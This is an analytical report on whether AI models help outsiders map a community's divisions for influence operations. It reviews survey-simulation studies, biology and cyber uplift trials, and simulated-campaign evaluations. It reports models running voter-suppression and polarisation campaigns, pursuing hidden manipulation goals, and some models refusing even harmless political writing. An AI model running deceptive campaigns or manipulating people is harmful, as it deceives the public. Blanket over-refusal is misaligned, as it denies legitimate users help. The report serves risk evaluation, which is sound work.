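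So the null results from Twitter are poor evidence about violence. But the difficulty of detecting a harm is no evidence that it occurs, and one could make the same argument about almost any model ability. The argument is more convincing when someone can explain why local knowledge would matter. A rumour is more likely to start a riot if it fits what a particular neighbourhood already fears, and an outsider would have to learn what those fears are. Investigators could check this by tracing the rumours behind actual riots and finding out who chose those rumours and how they knew what would work.

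### How to isolate the value of the map

A direct test would run covert campaigns in real towns, some with good maps of local divisions and some without. Bail and colleagues rejected a milder experiment, sending imitation Agency posts to social media users, as highly unethical. A safer study would have to keep the message and its reach constant, vary only the map, and measure whether an alliance broke.

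The wrongly tailored messages in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment suggest how to do this. Researchers could have groups of nine volunteers each play the council of an invented town for money. Two factions would earn a bonus for staying allied, but their members would have different private stakes in ten minor issues. An adviser trying to split them would choose one issue for the agenda. Some advisers would see an accurate map of the players' stakes, some a map with the stakes shuffled, and some no map. Everyone would then read the same neutral description of the chosen issue, so differences in wording or distribution could not explain the result.

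If alliances broke 20% of the time with a shuffled map and 35% of the time with an accurate one, about 135 groups in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All three conditions together would need roughly 3,650 people, fewer than took part in the Habermas Machine experiments. Comparing accurate maps with shuffled ones would show whether accuracy matters, and comparing accurate maps with no map would show whether an adviser could have done as well by guessing.

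Strangers playing for small sums have no chapels or family histories to defend, so the game could not predict how badly a real town would suffer. But if accurate maps hardly helped when every player was certain to read the message, they would be unlikely to help much in a town where most people never see it. A large effect would show that choosing the right issue matters, but not that an operator could get people to pay attention to it.

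A trial with real mediators would be more realistic. With the consent of everyone involved, researchers could randomly give some mediators a detailed briefing on a dispute and others a basic one, then compare how many reached agreements that lasted. If the detailed briefings made little difference, that would suggest people overestimate how much models will help either mediators or manipulators. If they made a large difference, developers would know that detailed knowledge helps settle disputes, but they would still have to infer how much it helps someone start one.

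## How accurately models describe the divisions in a population

A model can help a mediator or a manipulator only if its map of divisions is accurate. No published study appears to have tested whether models can find a community's wedge issues. But many researchers have tested the related skill of describing what groups disagree about, by having models predict how people answer surveys.

### Answering surveys as someone else

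Researchers use two methods to get a model's estimate of how a population divides on a question. One is to describe a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old dock worker who rents a house in Vellmouth, and ask how that person would answer a question about Sunday ferries. They repeat this for hundreds of people and count the answers. The other is to ask the model about a whole group, for example what percentage of dock families would say yes. They then compare the model's figures with a survey of real people.

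Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used the first method in *Out of One, Many* to create "silicon samples". They wrote backstories based on thousands of real respondents to American surveys and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer as each one. In one test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Judges thought that people had written 61.2% of GPT-3's lists, compared with 61.7% of the lists that people had in fact written.

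It is easier for a model to sound like a member of a group than to describe accurately what the group thinks. Argyle and colleagues set four conditions for a model that could stand in for real respondents, and three of them concern whether its text is convincing and fits the backstory it was given. Only the fourth bears directly on mapping divisions, because it requires the relationships between opinions, backgrounds and behaviour to match those among real people. They found evidence that GPT-3 met all four in American politics.

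Later studies were less encouraging. In 2023, Santurkar and others found large differences between models' opinions and those of American demographic groups. Describing a group in the prompt helped only modestly, according to the summary that Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026) give in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had ChatGPT play 7,530 respondents to a US election survey and rate how warmly they felt towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the ratings varied too little from person to person. The researchers then estimated how strongly each personal attribute, such as age or party, was related to each rating. Of these estimates, 48% differed significantly from the ones for real people, and about a third of those (about 15% of all the estimates)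 were in the wrong direction.

### How many respondents a model is worth

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 collections of survey and experimental data. A model scored 0 if it did no better than assuming that every answer was equally popular, and 100 if its predictions were perfect. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Models predicted the answers of specific groups less well than those of whole populations. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and political ideology (5 points), which are common fault lines. But *SimBench* selected questions on which groups differed most, so the drop may be smaller on ordinary questions.

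Models have improved since then. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, published the most up-to-date results on 1 December. They say a model is worth a certain number of respondents if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as a survey of that many randomly chosen people:

respondents = variance of one person's answer ÷ the model's mean squared error

Suppose 60% of a population would answer yes and 40% no. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A model that predicts 70% and 30% has a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so on this question it is as accurate as a random sample of 0.48 ÷ 0.02 = 24 respondents would be on average. Bang and colleagues average the variance and the squared error over many questions before dividing.

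On 961 older survey questions, the 16 models tested were as accurate as surveys of between 6 and 23 people, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate. On 250 questions from polls conducted in October and early November 2026, after the models' training had ended, they were as accurate as surveys of between 7 and 49 people. A survey of 49 people is typically off by about seven percentage points on a question that splits 60 to 40. If a model did as well as that in Vellmouth, it would save an outsider from having to question 49 random residents, which would take a day or two and might attract attention.

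Some of the best model's predictions were much worse than its average. A tenth of the older questions accounted for half of its squared error. Checking against a second model is a poor way to find these errors, because when the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

### Why a correct average can hide a division

Suppose Vellmouth's three groups are the same size, and two invented models predict how each would answer.

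| | Real survey | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Allow ferries on Sundays** | | | |
| Dock families | 85% | 50% | 95% |
| Chapels | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Commuters | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Town average | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gap between dock families and chapels | 75 points | 0 points | 90 points |
| **Allow dogs on the beach** | | | |
| Dock families | 50% | 48% | 75% |
| Chapels | 45% | 48% | 15% |
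| Commuters | 50% | 48% | 55% |
| Town average | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| Gap between dock families and chapels | 5 points | 0 points | 60 points |

Both models get the town average right on Sunday ferries and on dogs. Model A gives every group the same figure, so it misses the dispute over ferries. Model B finds that dispute but also reports one about dogs that doesn't exist. A manipulator who trusted Model B could waste months on the wrong issue.

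Bang and colleagues tested a method very similar to Model A. They used the real national results of weekly American polls to predict the results for each of 20 groups, defined by characteristics such as age and party. This crude method was as accurate as polling 15 people from the group. Claude Fable 5.2, with no real results to work from, was as accurate as polling 27, and the weakest of the 11 GPT and Claude models was as accurate as polling 6. For groups with similar views, such as men and women, the national result was as accurate as polling 179 people, compared with 34 for the best model.

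A model can also get the gap between groups right and the levels wrong. Li and colleagues compared loneliness among younger and older adults in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, using a scale from 3 to 9. DeepSeek V4 Flash underestimated how lonely both age groups were, but in France and Italy its errors for the two groups were almost the same size, so its age gaps there were off by less than 0.1 points.

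*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how much models' errors shrink when one country's predicted figure is subtracted from another's. Six models, most of them well behind today's best, predicted answers to 60 questions in 12 countries. About 38% of the variance in their errors was the same for every model and every country, so the subtraction removed it. The average error was still 17 points for differences between countries, compared with 20 points for single countries. Where the data allowed a clear verdict, 63.7% of the predicted differences were off by more than ten points. The study only compares countries, and a model might be better or worse at comparing groups within a country.

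### Stereotyped groups

The most common error, like Model B's, is to overstate how much people's opinions depend on their group. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on American attitudes and on values in 63 countries. When asked for the probability of each answer, the models reproduced the overall spread of American opinion quite well, but they tied people's opinions far too closely to their group.

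Chen and colleagues measured the division between groups by calculating how much of the variation in answers group membership explains. The share is 0% if the groups' average answers are all the same, and 100% if knowing someone's group is enough to know their answer. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

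The models also did a marketing task close to what a manipulator would want, which was to find the group with the most extreme view on an issue. Claude Sonnet 4.6, giving one answer per simulated person, chose the wrong group in half of the American cases and 72% of the international ones. The gap it reported between groups was typically more than twice the real one. In 28% of the international cases, it reported a gap of at least 25 points where the real gap was 10 points or less. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points in reality but by 74 in the model's answers.

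Models may exaggerate divisions partly because they tend to give each group's most common answer. Suppose 55% of Vellmouth's commuters and 45% of its chapelgoers want a bandstand. A model that always gives the most common answer will report that every commuter wants one and no chapelgoer does, which turns a gap of 10 points into 100. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) suggest that this tendency makes models' answers too uniform. It is also why researchers often do better by asking a model what percentage of a group holds each view. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) found that asking for percentages generally predicted opinion within a demographic group better than simulating the group's members one at a time.

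The same habit could make each of two camps look more united than it is. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated American publics are more polarised than real ones but less varied within each party. This is a serious flaw for anyone looking for wedge issues. Such a model might correctly show that Vellmouth's north bank opposes its south bank but miss that the north bank is itself divided about Sundays.

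The extra training that teaches models to follow instructions may contribute to the problem. Hu and colleagues compared models before and after this training and found that it improved predictions on questions where most people agreed but worsened them on the questions that divided people most.

A stereotype can even lead a model to reverse the gap between two groups. In all four countries in the loneliness study, younger adults were lonelier than older ones. When simulating individuals, Mistral Small 4 made older adults lonelier in three of the countries and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in two, regardless of how the researchers framed the request. Asking for percentages helped here too. In France, it cut GPT-5.6 Terra's error on the age gap from 0.76 points to 0.04.

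Researchers disagree about whether better models will solve this. Chen and colleagues found that larger models stereotyped at least as much as smaller ones. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) found in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* that predictions of opinion improve steadily as developers train models with more computing power. Larger models also did better in Bang and colleagues' tests.

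These findings are compatible if larger models know more about each group but still exaggerate the differences between groups. There is some reason to think the newest models exaggerate less. A model that doubles every gap is no more accurate than Model A. If a group is really 20 points above the average, the doubling model places it 20 points too high and Model A places it 20 points too low. Claude Fable 5.2 was clearly more accurate than the national result, so it probably doesn't double the typical gap. But Bang and colleagues asked it for percentages, and asking it to play individual residents might produce a much more distorted map.

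### Reading divisions from online text

A model could also learn about a community by reading what people there write. Burghardt and colleagues tested part of this in their 2024 study. GPT-4 sorted social media posts by the experts' list of "concerns", and a smaller model learned from GPT-4's labels. To check the smaller model, experts labelled 10,000 of the French posts and 3,600 of the Philippine ones. The researchers describe its accuracy as reasonable, but they did not check GPT-4 directly.

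In another part of the study, GPT-3.5 received descriptions of 126 past influence operations and wrote ten posts for each. It then had to identify each operation's target country and political goal from the posts. Its answers were close to the original descriptions, with some mistakes. This was much easier than analysing real propaganda, because the same model had written the posts from descriptions that contained the answers.

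*Manufactured Divisiveness* (Ferrara, 2026) studied 25 million real tweets from seven campaigns that Twitter had linked to governments. A model looked for posts that were hostile or divisive towards some group. Of the 5,457 posts it flagged, about half attacked people for their identity, 30% attacked political opponents, and 20% attacked foreign states and their policies. The mix differed greatly between campaigns, so a model can help show what kind of division a campaign is trying to exploit.

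To check the labels, Ferrara used Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people read the same 100 posts and each calls 40 divisive. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 52 posts, since 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. If they actually agree on 76, kappa is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

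On 100 randomly selected posts, Ferrara's model agreed with a human judge at a kappa of 0.82. Ferrara then gave three experts 102 posts, many of them borderline. The experts agreed only moderately with each other, with kappas between 0.37 and 0.50. The best of 19 models reached 0.601 against the experts' majority verdict.

The best of the 19 models agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas between 0.45 and 0.52 when compared with each expert separately. Its agreement with their majority verdict does not show that it outperformed them, because a majority verdict is more stable than one person's opinion and the top score among 19 models on so few posts is partly due to luck. Newer models were not necessarily better. Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged only about a fifth of the posts that most of the experts considered divisive.

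Recognising a divisive post is also very different from mapping a population's divisions. The posts Ferrara studied show what the operators thought would divide people, but they don't show what actually divided them.

### Small places, missing languages and recent events

Models describe some populations much less accurately than others. On surveys from Africa and Latin America, and on one international collection, the best model in Bang and colleagues' tests was only as informative as 13 to 17 respondents. Ziems and colleagues expect slower progress for populations that appear less often in English web text.

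More data from the internet may not fix this, because people who are online can be unrepresentative. Schroeder and colleagues cite an estimate that 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Those who do are more likely to be educated, well off and living in cities. A model trained on their posts might describe disputes among a country's journalists, officials and emigrants quite well, but contain little information about a dispute between two villages. Some of the posts may also come from earlier influence operations.

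The loneliness study and *SimBench* both used English for every country, so they do not show whether a model would do better or worse if asked in the local language.

None of these studies tested a model on a single town. *SimBench* even leaves out combinations such as women aged 30 to 49, because too few people in each combination answered the surveys. For a place like Vellmouth, a model might rely on information about similar groups elsewhere. It could correctly predict that strict chapels oppose Sunday ferries, but it would have no basis for predicting that Vellmouth's chapels object mainly to sailings during morning services.

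Recent events seem to reduce the models' accuracy less than one might expect, at least on national polls. The models were worth more respondents on the new polls than on the older surveys, mainly because the new polls came mostly from the United States and Western Europe. Opinion on familiar issues also changes slowly. When a weekly poll repeated a question, the earlier result, typically from 12 days before, was worth 286 respondents. But a new dispute has no earlier result, and if the ferry company applied last week, a model without search tools may not know that Sunday sailing is an issue.

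Good results on older surveys can also be misleading. Claude Fable 5.2 was as informative as 345 respondents on one famous American survey, but only as informative as 13 to 79 on the six other survey programmes. Bang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some of the published answers.

### How local data changes the picture

A small amount of real data can make a model's estimates far more accurate. Suppose Vellmouth's council holds a referendum on Sunday ferries and publishes only the total, 50% in favour. Without that result, a model estimates support at 62% for the town and 22% for the chapels. Both estimates are 12 points too high, but the 40-point gap between them is correct. Subtracting that gap from the real total gives 10%, the chapels' actual level of support.

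Bang and colleagues applied this correction to the 20 American groups. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates had been as accurate as a sample of 27 respondents, and the correction made them as accurate as a sample of 116. When the researchers instead put the national result in the prompt and let the model adjust its own answer, the equivalent sample rose to 163. On a question that splits 60 to 40, going from 27 to 163 would cut the typical error from about nine points to four. A published total can therefore help a model describe fairly well how groups differ, even though the total contains no information about any one group, provided that the model already has a rough idea of the gaps between them. It probably does for Democrats and Republicans, but nobody has shown that it does for local groups such as the dock families and chapels of a small port.

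Bang and colleagues also did not let the models search the web. One of their experiments suggests that general searches would add little. When they gave Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 29 results from other American polls taken in the same week, its worth rose only from 30 respondents to 31. When they gave it results for other questions in the same survey, its worth rose to 54. By analogy, a search could help a great deal if it found the council's own survey of Vellmouth, but might not if it found only national polls about Sunday trading. The operator of the Malaysian platform supplied real voter records instead of relying on what Claude had learned in training.

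A model given local data can still describe some groups less accurately than others. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a simulator that learned from a small pilot survey. On one measure of agreement with real answers, it scored 0.85 for all respondents but only 0.40 for conservatives. The conservative group was small, so the 0.40 is uncertain. A map that is wrong about one side of a dispute could badly mislead a mediator.

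### Which kinds of help models can give

These studies provide good evidence about how well models describe disagreements, but not about the other three kinds of help a user could ask for in Vellmouth. Models can describe disagreements roughly for large groups in well-surveyed countries, and quite well if they have the overall result. A nine-point error would not hide a 75-point gap over Sunday ferries, but it could easily hide a small gap or make one appear where none exists.

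The survey studies do not test whether a model can name the groups in a population, because the researchers chose the groups and the questions. A model that can predict how chapelgoers would answer a question about ferries might not generate that question unprompted. The studies also do not cover advice on how to use a map of the divisions.

No one has shown that models can predict which disagreement would split a coalition. A split depends partly on people's ties to each other, which models may get wrong. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) compared model-generated social networks with Americans' reports of their own contact with Democrats and Republicans. The models overestimated this contact for some groups and underestimated it for others, and larger models made much the same errors. In Vellmouth, a model could accurately describe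 the chapels' views on Sunday ferries and still be wrong about whether they would leave the Harbour List, because it had no information about the lifeboat crew they share with the dock families.

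## How uplift has been measured in biology, cyber security and influence operations

Checking a model's answers against a survey shows how accurate they are, but not how much uplift they provide. Researchers in biology have measured uplift by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. Tests for influence operations are newer, and most measure something other than uplift.

### How an uplift trial works

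Suppose researchers want to know how much a model helps outsiders understand the town of Vellmouth. They recruit 60 people who have never been there and randomly assign 30 to use a search engine and the model, and the other 30 to use only the search engine. Everyone has a day to write a report on what divides the town. Experts score each report from 0 to 10 without knowing who had the model.

uplift = average score with the model − average score without it

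Participants are assigned to groups at random because people who choose to use a model may already be better at research than people who don't. The experts don't know which group wrote each report, so they can't mark it up or down for a model's involvement. The comparison group needs realistic tools, or the measured uplift will include what people could have found with a search engine.

If the two groups average 6.1 and 5.0, the uplift is 1.1 points. But individual scores vary, and with only 60 people the estimate is imprecise. If the standard deviation in each group is 2 points, the standard error of the difference is √(2²/30 + 2²/30), or about 0.52. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.1 to 2.1 points, so the model might have helped a lot or hardly at all.

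### Biology trials on paper and in the laboratory

Early trials found little uplift. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), researchers at RAND, an American research institute, asked 12 small teams to plan a biological attack on paper. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. Experts scored how viable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, though with so few teams the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

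OpenAI published a larger trial of GPT-4 in the same month. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

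Trials of newer models have found much larger effects on written work. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a small trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible.

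The models often did better alone than the novices did when using them. Testing a model alone can therefore overstate uplift, because people may ask the wrong questions or ignore good answers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a different result from a real laboratory. In the trial, 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. Only 5.2% of those with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. The researchers estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

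The computer trial and the laboratory trial used different tasks, so the laboratory may not explain the whole gap between their results. Still, the results suggest that a large improvement in what people know may lead to a much smaller improvement in what they can do. The same could be true of influence operations, where a stranger with a model might write a far better report on Vellmouth and still fail to get anyone there to believe a leaflet.

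The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is the testing report the company published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

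### Cyber security, where a test can check the result

*CyberSecEval 3* (2024) tested uplift in hacking. It asked 62 Meta employees, about half of them security experts, to break into a practice network, first with ordinary tools and then with Meta's Llama 3 model as well. Non-experts got through 22% more stages of the attack with the model, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Everyone used the model second, so practice could also explain some of the improvement, a problem that random assignment would have avoided.

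Newer models need much less from the person using them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic decided not to release the model generally and gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive work.

Comparing two groups of people becomes less important when a model can carry out a whole attack. Researchers can run the attack on a test machine to see whether it works, without needing a panel of experts to agree that the code looks dangerous.

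### GPT-3 and "narrative wedging"

CSET's 2021 study of GPT-3 is the closest early precedent for testing whether a model can divide people. The researchers tried the model on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns, such as rewriting news articles to suit a particular worldview. Another task, which they called "narrative wedging", was to write messages that would prompt members of particular groups, often defined by race or religion, to act or amplify divisions.

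A person worked with GPT-3 on this task, and the researchers reported that such a team could produce credible targeted messages "in just minutes", which suggests at least some uplift in speed. But credibility is a judgement about the writing, and they did not report whether the messages divided anyone. They did test a separate task, persuasion, on the public. The share of people who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and humans had selected.

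Narrative wedging tests knowledge of divisions only slightly, because it starts with a group to target. In Vellmouth, the equivalent would be to tell GPT-3 to write to chapelgoers about Sunday ferries and then ask whether the leaflet sounded convincing. The tester would already have done the hardest step, working out that ferries would split the Harbour List and port ownership would not, so a model whose training data never mentioned the town could do well.

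CSET also found that GPT-3 used stereotypes and racist language in these messages. That might not be a disadvantage for a propagandist who wants to provoke anger, but it would be for someone who wants an accurate map, because stereotypes make groups look further apart than they are. A model could therefore get better at writing divisive messages without getting better at finding divisions, and a test that scores only the messages would not show this.

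### Anthropic's simulated campaigns

Anthropic introduced a more ambitious test with Claude Mythos Preview. The model runs an influence operation on a simulated social media platform, where it can post and where moderators and opponents get in its way. Anthropic uses two scenarios:

- In the voter suppression scenario, a user tells the model to run a fake grassroots campaign that discourages people from voting for a particular candidate.
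- In the domestic polarisation scenario, a user tells it to identify demographic fault lines and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each culture.

Among the published developer safety tests covered here, the polarisation scenario comes closest to testing whether a model can map a community's divisions, because the task includes finding them.

The company tests a helpful-only model, a version in which it has reduced or removed the training to refuse harmful requests. The finished versions refused to take part, so testing only those would have revealed almost nothing about what the model can do.

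In the original version of the test, a model's score was the share of 70 criteria that it met in each scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) gives two examples of these criteria: posting at realistic times for a stated location, and revising content in response to engagement data. Each scenario ran nine times, three at each of three levels of resistance from the platform.

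By July, Anthropic had made the test harder. A model now had to find phone numbers and email addresses before it could open accounts. It could read replies to its posts, and the user might change the goal halfway through. Anthropic also began to vary the size of the operation, and reported the median score, out of 32 points, from eight runs at the highest difficulty.

| Helpful-only model | Original test: voter suppression | Original test: polarisation | Harder test: voter suppression | Harder test: polarisation |
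|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Scores rose quickly. In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most steps, and outside evaluators agreed. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored near the maximum on the harder test, so the test can no longer clearly separate a model that barely reaches a worrying level from one that far exceeds it.

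Anthropic compares the results with two thresholds. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must run a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing. Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because scores reached the test's ceiling and partly because Claude played the campaign's targets.

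Simulated targets are an even bigger problem for a test of fault lines. When models play members of a group, they tend to exaggerate how much the group's opinions differ from everyone else's. A simulated chapelgoer may therefore give a stereotypical response to a message, and the model running the campaign may hold the same stereotype. It could then gain points for exploiting a division that hardly exists among real people. This is an inference from the survey research, and Anthropic has not reported testing it.

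A high score could also have little to do with knowledge of divisions. The cards report one total for each scenario and no separate score for whether the model chose the right fault lines. A model that identifies them correctly but loses its accounts to moderators could score the same as one that chooses badly but keeps posting. Anthropic attributed Opus 4.8's gains over earlier models mainly to how it dealt with obstacles such as suspended accounts, and the quality of its content had hardly changed.

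Opus 4.8 did worse on polarisation than on voter suppression in the original version of the test (55.1% against 73.3%), but better on polarisation in the harder version (24 points against 21). The two scenarios stayed the same, so the reversal probably reflects changes to the platform and the scoring. Neither result is good evidence that models are especially good or bad at exploiting fault lines.

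The test also doesn't measure uplift directly, because it has no comparison group of human operators working without the model. It measures how much of a campaign the model can run by itself. This is useful for assessing swarms of AI agents, but it could miss how much the model helps a consultant who wants one good report and has people to do everything else, because the report would count as only a small part of the campaign.

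### Success and effort in manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies of manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether to support a policy. A control group then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the subject for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of pushing them towards one side. For some participants, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. For others, they gave it the goal without any techniques and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

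Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it. In the policy studies, they could agree to sign a petition or donate part of their payment. The organisations were invented and nobody lost money, but participants didn't know that until the end.

The studies measure efficacy and propensity separately. Efficacy is how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour, compared with the control group. Propensity is how often the model used any of eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false promises. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one technique in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Both versions changed beliefs more often than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly, so counting manipulative replies was a poor way to predict who would change their mind.

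People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it attacked or excluded other groups, which is the technique closest to exploiting a fault line. Akbulut and colleagues present these correlations as exploratory and did not correct them for the number of comparisons, so the results are only weak evidence that turning people against a group helps to persuade them.

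Success in one subject did not reliably predict success in another. The model was most effective in finance, less so in public policy and least effective in health. In health, the version given only a goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's beliefs, perhaps partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive. Results also differed between countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the United Kingdom or the United States, 22 showed a significant difference.

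This is a reason not to rely on one good result when testing whether a model can map divisions. A model that maps the divisions in a large country well may do poorly on a port or a trade union. The experiment measured persuasion, so it does not establish how much mapping results would differ between communities, but a developer would need some evidence before assuming that a single score applied to all of them.

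It is also useful to distinguish a model's efficacy, meaning how well it finds wedge issues when asked, from its propensity to raise them unprompted. A model might have high efficacy and very low propensity. Efficacy matters more for influence operations, because someone planning one will ask. Propensity would matter if a resident asked about ferry timetables and the model brought up the community's wedge issues.

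Akbulut and colleagues tested the model only as the manipulator, not as a tool for influence campaigns. They acknowledge that one-to-one conversations reveal only part of how AI might manipulate groups or whole societies. Google DeepMind's capability level for manipulation has a similar gap, since it concerns people who interact with the model directly.

### Refusals, simulated populations and investigations

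A refusal benchmark tests whether a model will help with a task, but its results are easy to mistake for a measure of ability. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) collects claims from media and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments. Each week it selects 50 harmful claims that fact-checking has not found to be true and asks 17 models to write content supporting them. It words each request in four ways, from a plain request for a social media post to one that casts the model as a news influencer or campaigner.

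A model's integrity score is the share of its responses that neither repeated the claim at full strength nor made it worse. Scores ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The Ministral models often invented details that made a claim more harmful. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did so, but it repeated the claim at full strength in 44.5% of its responses.

These scores would be a poor guide to which models could map Vellmouth best. Mistral's models, including a small one much weaker than today's leading systems, had some of the lowest scores because they usually did what the researchers asked. A far more capable model could score much higher by refusing. Like CSET's wedging task, the benchmark also does not require a model to discover what divides an audience, because every request supplies the claim.

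Quelle and colleagues also checked why models refused. Some of the safer models tended to refuse any political writing, even when the claims were harmless. All but one of the Chinese models complied less often when asked to repeat accurate claims that criticised China, at rates 55 to 78 percentage points lower than for similar harmless claims. A refusal benchmark for mapping divisions would have the same weakness, because a model could get a perfect score by refusing everyone, including mediators.

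Simulation offers more control. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, built a simulated social network and ran it with up to 100,000 agents. Some agents act as ordinary users and others as operators of an influence campaign. A hidden manager guides the operators through ten phases, which start with reconnaissance. The researchers run the simulation once with the operators and once without them, and calculate what they call directional lift:

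directional lift = users' movement towards the campaign's goal with operators − their movement without operators

If average support for Sunday ferries rises by 6 points with the operators and by 2 points without them, the lift is 4 points. The researchers can also trace the change to the posts each user saw. This would be almost impossible on a real platform, where they could not rerun the same month without the campaign.

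But the researchers also set the rule that decides how far a post moves a user. If the rule makes users respond strongly to messages about their own group, a campaign that targets groups will probably do well. Olejnik and colleagues say that directional lift does not estimate persuasion in the real world. A simulation could show what would happen if an assumption about wedge issues were true, but it could not test that assumption.

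Investigations of actual misuse examine real operations instead of simulated victims or hypothetical requests. After finding an operation, Anthropic's investigators can judge how much Claude added to its speed, scale and depth. In the Malaysian case, speed would mean the time saved on profiling constituencies, and scale would include the network of fake accounts. Depth would be most relevant to mapping a community's divisions, because it would include anything the operator could not have worked out alone.

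Such judgements are realistic but have no comparison group. Nobody can observe the same operator building the same platform without Claude, so investigators have to estimate what would have happened. They also see only the operations they have caught.

### What carries over to mapping divisions

Most of the design of a biology trial would suit a study of mapping, but researchers would need to choose the participants carefully. Uplift depends on who uses the model, so a developer could not use results from experienced political consultants to judge how much the model helps newcomers.

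The tools given to the comparison group matter just as much. A search engine alone would be a fair comparison if a real operator would have nothing else, but many could also pay a local journalist for an afternoon's advice. If the journalist would have named Sunday ferries at once, the model mainly saves the operator the journalist's fee and the risk that the journalist talks.

Scoring is much harder to copy. Researchers can observe whether cells grow or die in a laboratory and whether attack code opens a test machine, and they can survey chapelgoers to find out how many oppose Sunday ferries. Each result provides ground truth, an independently established answer against which researchers score a model's answer. But there is no agreed answer to which issue would split the Harbour List, because it has not split.

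Experts could supply an answer, as they did for the written biology plans, but those scorers could draw on established science about what would work. People who know Vellmouth well might disagree about its politics. The harbour master might be sure that the chapels would leave the alliance over Sundays, and a chapel elder might be equally sure that they would complain but stay. In Ferrara's study, three experts agreed only moderately on whether individual posts were divisive, and predicting how an alliance will behave is probably harder.

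Agreement among experts would not prove an answer correct either. If they had learned about the town from the same newspapers as the model, they might share its mistakes. Both would then overlook an issue that the party's leaders had kept quiet about, and a participant who correctly identified it by talking to dock workers would lose marks.

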